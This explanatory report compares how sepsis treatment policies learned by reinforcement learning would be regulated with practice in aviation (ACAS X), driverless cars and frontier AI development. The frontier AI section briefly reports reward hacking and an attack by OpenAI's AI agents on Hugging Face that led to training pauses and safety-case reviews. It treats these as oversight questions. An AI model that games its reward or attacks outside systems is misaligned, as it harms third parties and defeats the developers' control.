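The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice a doctor can review. Software that processes a patient's data to guide treatment is generally a device. Rule 11 bases its risk class on the harm a wrong decision could cause, and puts it in class III, the highest, if that harm could be death or irreversible deterioration. A sepsis dosing policy meets this condition even if it only advises doctors. Rule 22 also places closed-loop treatment systems in class III if their diagnostic function significantly determines how the device treats the patient.

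Before selling a class III device, a manufacturer needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products against EU law. Article 61 also requires a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. This requirement is closer to the prospective evidence the researchers demand than anything in the US decision support guidance.

The AI Act also applies. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer can combine the documentation for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. Three of the Act's articles are especially relevant to treatment policies.

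| Article | What the Act requires | What this could mean for a treatment policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Suitable data governance, including for collection, preparation and aggregation. Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Checks on whether the data record orders or doses given, and on how time windows change the order of events |
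| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | A way to reject a dose, and a display that shows when few similar patients received it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, with accuracy measures in the instructions | Tests with missing or wrong inputs, and a safe fallback |

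For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which can happen when a policy retrains on doses that its previous version recommended. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment, much as under a US change control plan.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, although the Medical Device Regulation already does. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, it postponed them to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I,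 where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The 2002 regulations, which are based on older EU directives, place much decision support software in class I, where manufacturers usually certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. The UK has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In England, suppliers of health IT to the National Health Service must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0129. It requires a hazard log and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use).

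### Advisory, automatic and learning systems compared

The same sepsis policy would face different questions depending on how a hospital used it.

| | Advises a doctor | Controls a pump | Keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A device unless it meets all four criteria | A device | A device if used in either of these ways, and changes need an authorised plan or possibly a new submission |
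| European Union | Class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm | Class III if its diagnostic function significantly determines treatment | The same class, with planned changes specified at the first assessment |
| Main safeguard | A doctor who can understand and reject the advice | Dose limits, alarms and a safe fallback | Tests before each change, and limits on what can change |
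| Hardest thing to show | That the doctor would notice subtle errors | That control of blood pressure improves survival | That the new version is no worse than the old one |

### Research recommendations without a regulatory counterpart

Regulators and researchers agree on many general principles, but the regulatory documents rarely address problems specific to learning from past treatment.

| Research recommendation | Closest regulatory counterpart | What is missing |
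|---|---|---|
| Use representative data and describe their preparation | FDA guidance; AI Act, Article 10 | A specific check that no state contains information from the future |
| Report the reward and its weights | FDA asks for the logic of decision support software | A clear request for the reward |
| Report effective sample size | None apparent | The number of patients who actually inform the estimate |
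| Compare several off-policy estimators | None apparent | A test of whether the estimator rates random dosing above doctors' care |
| Test sensitivity to hidden confounding | General duties to examine data for bias | A measure such as Γ |
| Limit doses and define a fallback | FDA closed-loop guidance | Limits based on how many past patients support an action |
| Record overrides | FDA closed-loop guidance recommends logging interventions | The doctor's intended dose before seeing the advice |
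| Run the system silently first | None apparent | A standard length or pass mark |
| Test prospectively with patients | EU rules on clinical investigations; US requirements vary by device | A general requirement for a randomised trial |
| Control updates | US change control plans; AI Act, Article 43 | A reliable way to evaluate new doses from old records |

Regulators can ask for information that the published guidance does not recommend including. FDA reviewers can question any evidence in a submission, and a notified body can ask for more. But a manufacturer that follows the guidance closely could submit an off-policy estimate without revealing how few patients the estimate depends on.

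A good randomised trial makes this gap less important, because its result does not depend on reweighting old records. The gap matters more when the manufacturer later retrains the policy and uses records to argue that no new trial is needed. A change control plan could close part of the gap by setting a minimum effective sample size in advance and requiring the manufacturer to keep the old version if the new data fall below it.

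## Comparison with aviation, automated driving and frontier AI

Medical regulators have no settled way to judge software that makes a long series of treatment decisions, but they are not the only people with this problem. Aviation authorities have approved a collision avoidance system whose advice comes from the same mathematics as the AI Clinician's. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and OpenAI has paused the training of its newest models over safety concerns. Six questions make it easier to compare these fields with medicine:

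- What evidence do developers need before they expose people to the system?
- How good is the simulator?
- What limits the system while it runs?
- What is the human's role?
- Who checks the evidence independently?
- How do people learn about incidents?

### How ACAS X works out its advice

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells them to climb, descend or level off. The system regulators currently require, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows a long list of if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also gave more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew. Its designated successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision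 Avoidance System X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers calculated from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning.

The version for airliners has the same components as the sepsis problem:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the previous advice, and τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated horizontally.
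- **Action:** one of a fixed set of vertical manoeuvres, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more, or no advice.
- **Transition probabilities:** how the aircraft will probably move next, allowing for random changes by the other aircraft (the "intruder") and a delay before the pilot responds.
- **Reward:** a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.

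The calculation starts at τ = 0, where it is obvious which states are collisions, and works backwards one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the advice available there.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 100. If the chance of a collision is 0.5 percent without an alert and 0.1 percent with one, the average penalty is 50 points without an alert and 110 with one, so the system does not give an alert. If the chances rise to 5 percent and 1 percent, the average penalties are 500 and 200, so the system gives an alert.

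ACAS X trades collisions against nuisance alerts, much as a treatment policy can trade a disaster against many small rewards. The designers could accept this trade-off because they could measure the resulting collision risk in simulation and adjust the penalties, and they spent 15 months alternating between these two steps. They also add penalties when the system looks up its advice, for example to discourage descents near the ground.

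Because the sensors are imperfect, the system estimates a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to average the penalties for each action. In an invented example, the intruder may be slightly above or slightly below the aircraft. Climbing has a penalty of 100 if the intruder is above and 10 if it is below, descending has the reverse, and waiting has a penalty of 30 either way. At even odds, climbing and descending both average 55, so the system waits. Once the intruder is 90 percent likely to be above, descending averages only 19, so the system recommends it.

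This shortcut assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after one step, so it assigns no value to actions that only provide information. That does little harm in aviation, where new readings arrive at least every few seconds, but in a hospital the best next step is often another test.

The AI Clinician also relies on a table filled in by dynamic programming. The crucial difference is that its transition probabilities came from the records of past patients, so confounding could distort them. The reason a patient received a treatment can also affect the outcome, whereas an aircraft climbs when the pilot pulls up, whatever the pilot's reason.

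### Simulation, proof and flight tests

To test a collision avoidance system, engineers need realistic encounters between aircraft. The encounter models used for ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another moves the aircraft forward in time. If both aircraft are talking to air traffic control, the model has to generate their paths together, because a controller's instructions make the paths depend on each other.

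The usual measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Simulations suggest that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft carries it and about 62 times less likely if both do and their pilots follow the advice. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a study of ACAS X prototypes, reports that the new system was safer than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

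Near collisions are so rare that most runs of an ordinary simulation don't contain one. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, which is difficult to use in sepsis research. If 1 in 100,000 real encounters is dangerous, engineers can make half of the simulated encounters dangerous and count each of those as 0.00002 of an encounter. These weights are exact because the engineers set both probabilities, whereas sepsis researchers have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Engineers can also run more simulations if the estimate is too imprecise.

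*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways the system could fail. The algorithm is rewarded for steering a simulated encounter towards a near collision through plausible events. The failures it finds show engineers where to look, but finding none does not prove the system is safe.

Formal verification can provide a proof, but only under stated assumptions. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from their closest approach. A pilot who responds after 5 seconds and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains 375 feet, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate. This is enough to avoid a near collision if the intruder stays level. If the intruder makes the same climb, the two aircraft are still at the same altitude. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats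 such encounters as games, which lets the analysis include the intruder's choices.

Flight tests can reveal errors in the simulator. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters, found several performance problems and used the data to correct its simulation tools. These flights were too few to show that the system was safe enough, since 279 encounters without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1 percent. The team then flew the system in normal operations across the United States for nine months, which led to further changes to its alerts and tracking.

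### Approval and use in the cockpit

Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions developed the standard for ACAS X. Other groups independently evaluated the design, and the committees discussed the results. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The published standard includes the system's logic as computer code, so manufacturers all implement the same logic. Aviation authorities then certify the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

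The pilot still flies the manoeuvre but has much less discretion than a doctor using a sepsis policy. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice. Pilot procedures now give TCAS advice priority over the controller's instructions. This makes sense partly because the two aircraft coordinate by sending messages such as "Do Not Climb", so a pilot who ignores the advice may fly into the other aircraft's escape path.

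Every time TCAS or ACAS X recommends a manoeuvre, it automatically broadcasts a record of the advice and the intruding aircraft. Regulators and researchers combine these records with radar data to study problems that did not end in an accident. Accident investigation is less complete than aviation's reputation suggests. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports complaints from safety advocates that national agencies have published too few reports to produce the recommendations that could prevent further accidents.

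Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate almost a hundred times lower than in 1970. Collision avoidance systems explain only part of this decline, because air traffic control and training also improved over the same period. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, although the collision avoidance system TCAS worked as intended. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

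ACAS X does not learn in flight, and its table is much easier to inspect than a large neural network. For newer methods, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them as a team (Level 2). The guidance describes a "W-shaped" process that requires developers to verify the trained model, then the version that will run on the aircraft. In a hospital, silent deployment can serve as a similar second check.

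Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a proposal to turn this work into formal specifications, with a second proposal planned for 2026. The first includes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Textbooks treat reinforcement learning as a separate category, so the specifications may not be enough for a learned treatment policy.

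### Safety cases for driverless cars

Under UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, developers write a safety case in which an argument and evidence support every claim. They also choose indicators that would show, after launch, that a claim is no longer true. The standard does not require a set number of test miles.

A small part of a safety case for a sepsis policy might look like this:

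| Claim | Evidence | Sign that the claim is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recommends withholding a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg | A check of every permitted combination of inputs | One such recommendation |
| The system has a current blood pressure whenever it gives advice | Silent deployment on live data | More than 1 percent of recommendations use an old reading |
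| Patients do at least as well as with usual care | A randomised trial | Adjusted mortality crosses a preset limit |

A developer might have excellent evidence for the first two claims and none for the third. The table makes this gap easy to see, but the argument cannot make up for the missing evidence.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, low sunlight may hide a pedestrian from a working camera, or a car may brake for a shadow. Developers who follow the standard look for such situations, reduce the risk, and search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

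Many dangers of a treatment policy also arise without a software fault. The policies that undertreated the sickest patients did what their training led them to do, so a search for faults would have found nothing. Developers can also foresee automation bias, and telling doctors to "check all recommendations" does little to prevent it.

Developers can test driving software in *shadow mode*, where it makes decisions without carrying them out while a human drives. Like silent deployment in a hospital, this cannot show what would have happened if the software had been in control, but that is easier to simulate for a car than for a patient. If the human braked and the software would have swerved, engineers can calculate quite accurately where the car would have gone over the next few seconds, though they still have to guess how other drivers would have reacted.

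The first international rules for fully driverless systems also rely on safety cases. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The main requirements include a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and reporting after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible and get an independent audit of their safety management (Alvarez, *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

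The rules rely more on these arguments and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a technology that can fail in too many ways for one test to cover, but it lets manufacturers choose favourable evidence, so the independent audit is essential. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

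### Crash reports and Waymo's record

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report these crashes even if a human took over just before the impact or the other driver was at fault.

Waymo's taxis had covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment, and 82 percent fewer with any reported injury.

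Waymo's website reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 for Waymo and about 50 for human drivers. The reduction is large, but with only 3 events, chance alone means its true size could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

The figures are much less informative about deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. If that national rate applied to Waymo's routes, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would typically have two or three deaths in 220 million miles, and would have none about one time in fifteen. The record also depends on where the cars drive. About 90 percent of the miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, which have little snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed but that the cars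 use only urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is observational. Nobody randomly assigned the journeys, so the company has to match its human benchmark to the roads its cars use. Confounding is probably a smaller problem than in sepsis, because the reported effect is so large and because automated driving is not concentrated on journeys with a high risk of a crash, whereas clinicians treat sicker patients more intensively. A sepsis treatment policy would probably have a much smaller benefit, and imperfect adjustment for severity could easily produce an apparent benefit of that size.

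### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. After training a model on large amounts of text and other data, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks such as programming. The model may find ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, just as a treatment policy can improve blood pressure without improving survival.

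OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release to this evidence and to an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

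OpenAI went further on 28 September, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

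卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the proposed review, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

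OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes release in three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it, and finally offers it to outside users. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company says it has introduced safety cases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

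OpenAI's own leaders make most of these decisions. The company also has outside experts and evaluators test safeguards, but testing a model does not by itself give them the power to stop its release. In aviation, a manufacturer cannot sell its collision avoidance equipment based only on an internal review.

The commitments are also largely voluntary. OpenAI (2026) has a separate framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, and says some of its internal practices go beyond the law. The company can change those practices itself, and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August as its models approached the thresholds. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on OpenAI's behalf in September, calls for mandatory national requirements.

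David Robinson, who formerly worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, thinks the company mostly fixes problems after they occur. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. The strictest of the new requirements followed the Hugging Face attack, which supports part of his criticism. But the pauses show that a company can stop expensive work before it has proof that the next run would cause harm.

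### The answers side by side

| Question | Aviation (ACAS X) | Automated driving | Frontier AI | Treatment policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before exposure | Simulation, formal proofs and flight tests | A safety case with simulation, track and road tests | Developers' evaluations and safety reviews | Estimates from old records, silent deployment and small trials |
| Simulator | Good for aircraft motion, weaker for human choices | Good for the car's motion, weaker for other road users | Test tasks that may differ from real use | Usually poor for patients' responses |
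| Limits while running | A fixed set of manoeuvres, with extra costs for unsuitable ones | Approved areas and conditions, and a way to stop safely | Isolation, monitoring and pauses | Forbidden doses, support limits and abstention |
| Human's role | Follow the advice promptly | None for the passenger | Investigate alerts and stop the system | Accept, change or reject each dose |
| Independent check | Standards committees and aviation authorities | Auditors and regulators, depending on the country | Outside evaluators with limited authority | Regulators and research ethics committees |
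| Incidents | Automatic records of advice, and accident investigations | Mandatory crash reports in the United States | Mostly developers' own reports, with some legal duties | Device reports and local logs |

### What medicine can borrow

A developer could adopt the safety case almost unchanged, and suppliers to the National Health Service in England already have to write one. OpenAI's dissent report would be a useful addition. A doctor and a statistician from outside the team could spend a week looking for explanations for the policy's estimated benefit other than that the policy works. They might find that doctors withheld a drug from dying patients, or that the estimate depends on 25 people. The team would have to respond in writing before anyone used the policy.

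Formal verification can also help with claims about the software's recommendations, but not with claims about the patient's survival. Engineers have used it on neural network versions of the ACAS X table, for example to check that the network always recommends a climb when the aircraft is level and the intruder is below. A hospital could similarly check that a policy never recommends "no fluid and no vasopressor" when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg.

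This check has to use each patient's actual measurements rather than the average for their state. A policy with 750 patient states and 25 actions has 18,750 combinations, which a computer can inspect in less than a second. But one state might contain patients with pressures of 50 and 66 mmHg, and a check based on their average of 58 would miss a recommendation that is dangerous for the patient at 50.

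Stress testing transfers well to clinical decision making for errors in the data feed. An algorithm could search for the smallest plausible combination of delayed results, missing values and wrong units that makes a policy recommend a dangerous dose. The search needs no model of how the patient would respond, because each test ends once the policy makes a recommendation.

Medicine could also copy the practice of giving every user the same published logic. If 50 hospitals used the same version of a policy and pooled their records, they would notice a rare problem much sooner than 50 hospitals with slightly different versions. But an error would reach all of them at once, which is a good reason to start with a few hospitals.

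### Where the comparison breaks down

Of these practices, simulation transfers least well. In the earlier example, a pilot who climbs 20 percent more slowly than expected still gains 300 feet, three times the distance needed to avoid a near collision. A sepsis simulator may get even the direction of an effect wrong, because doctors do not agree on whether a particular patient would benefit from more vasopressor. Its errors then accumulate over two days of treatment.

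The problem is smaller in type 1 diabetes, where the FDA already accepts a simulator in place of animal studies. Sepsis researchers could seek similar trust by testing whether a simulator reproduces the results of past randomised trials not used to build it. This would be the closest equivalent to checking an aircraft simulator against scripted flights. A simulator that failed this test would be unsuitable for judging a new policy, even if its simulated patients looked realistic.

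Medicine should not copy the priority pilots give to ACAS X either. Pilots have seconds to respond, the system tracks the other aircraft, and the advice has to fit what the other crew is doing. A doctor usually has more time and may have important information that the software lacks. Telling doctors to follow a sepsis policy when they disagree would require strong trial evidence, and even then they would need exceptions.

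Automatic pauses also have different consequences in these fields. When OpenAI stops a training run, it loses time and money, and a driverless car can often pull over. But if a pump suddenly stops giving a vasopressor to a patient in shock, the patient may die within minutes, so an alert should trigger a fallback dose rather than stop the pump. Requiring a full safety case before every offline training run in medicine would also make little sense, because a policy that learns from old records on an isolated computer cannot treat anyone. The safety case should be required before silent deployment on live patient data, and again before any policy learns from its own choices in patients.

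Medicine is ahead of the other fields in two respects. Research ethics committees can refuse a study before any patient takes part, and patients normally have to consent or have someone decide on their behalf. Pedestrians do not consent to share a road with a driverless car, and Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Medicine also has randomised trials, which neither Waymo's crash rates nor a frontier developer's internal evaluations can replace.

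Trials are especially practical in sepsis because death is common. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 2,700 in each group, whereas Waymo recorded only about 3 serious crashes in 220 million miles. But trials miss rare harms. If none of 2,700 treated patients suffered a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 900. Medicine would therefore still need continuous monitoring like aviation's after a successful trial.

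A crash-reporting rule would need changes to work in intensive care. A hospital that treats 500 sepsis patients a year with 21 percent mortality has about 105 deaths, and most would have happened with or without the system. If the hospital had to report every death that followed a recommendation, the few informative cases would be hard to find. It would be better to require a report whenever a recommendation broke a safety rule, even if the doctor rejected it and the patient recovered. Aviation already works this way, since ACAS X reports its advice whether or not the aircraft nearly collide.
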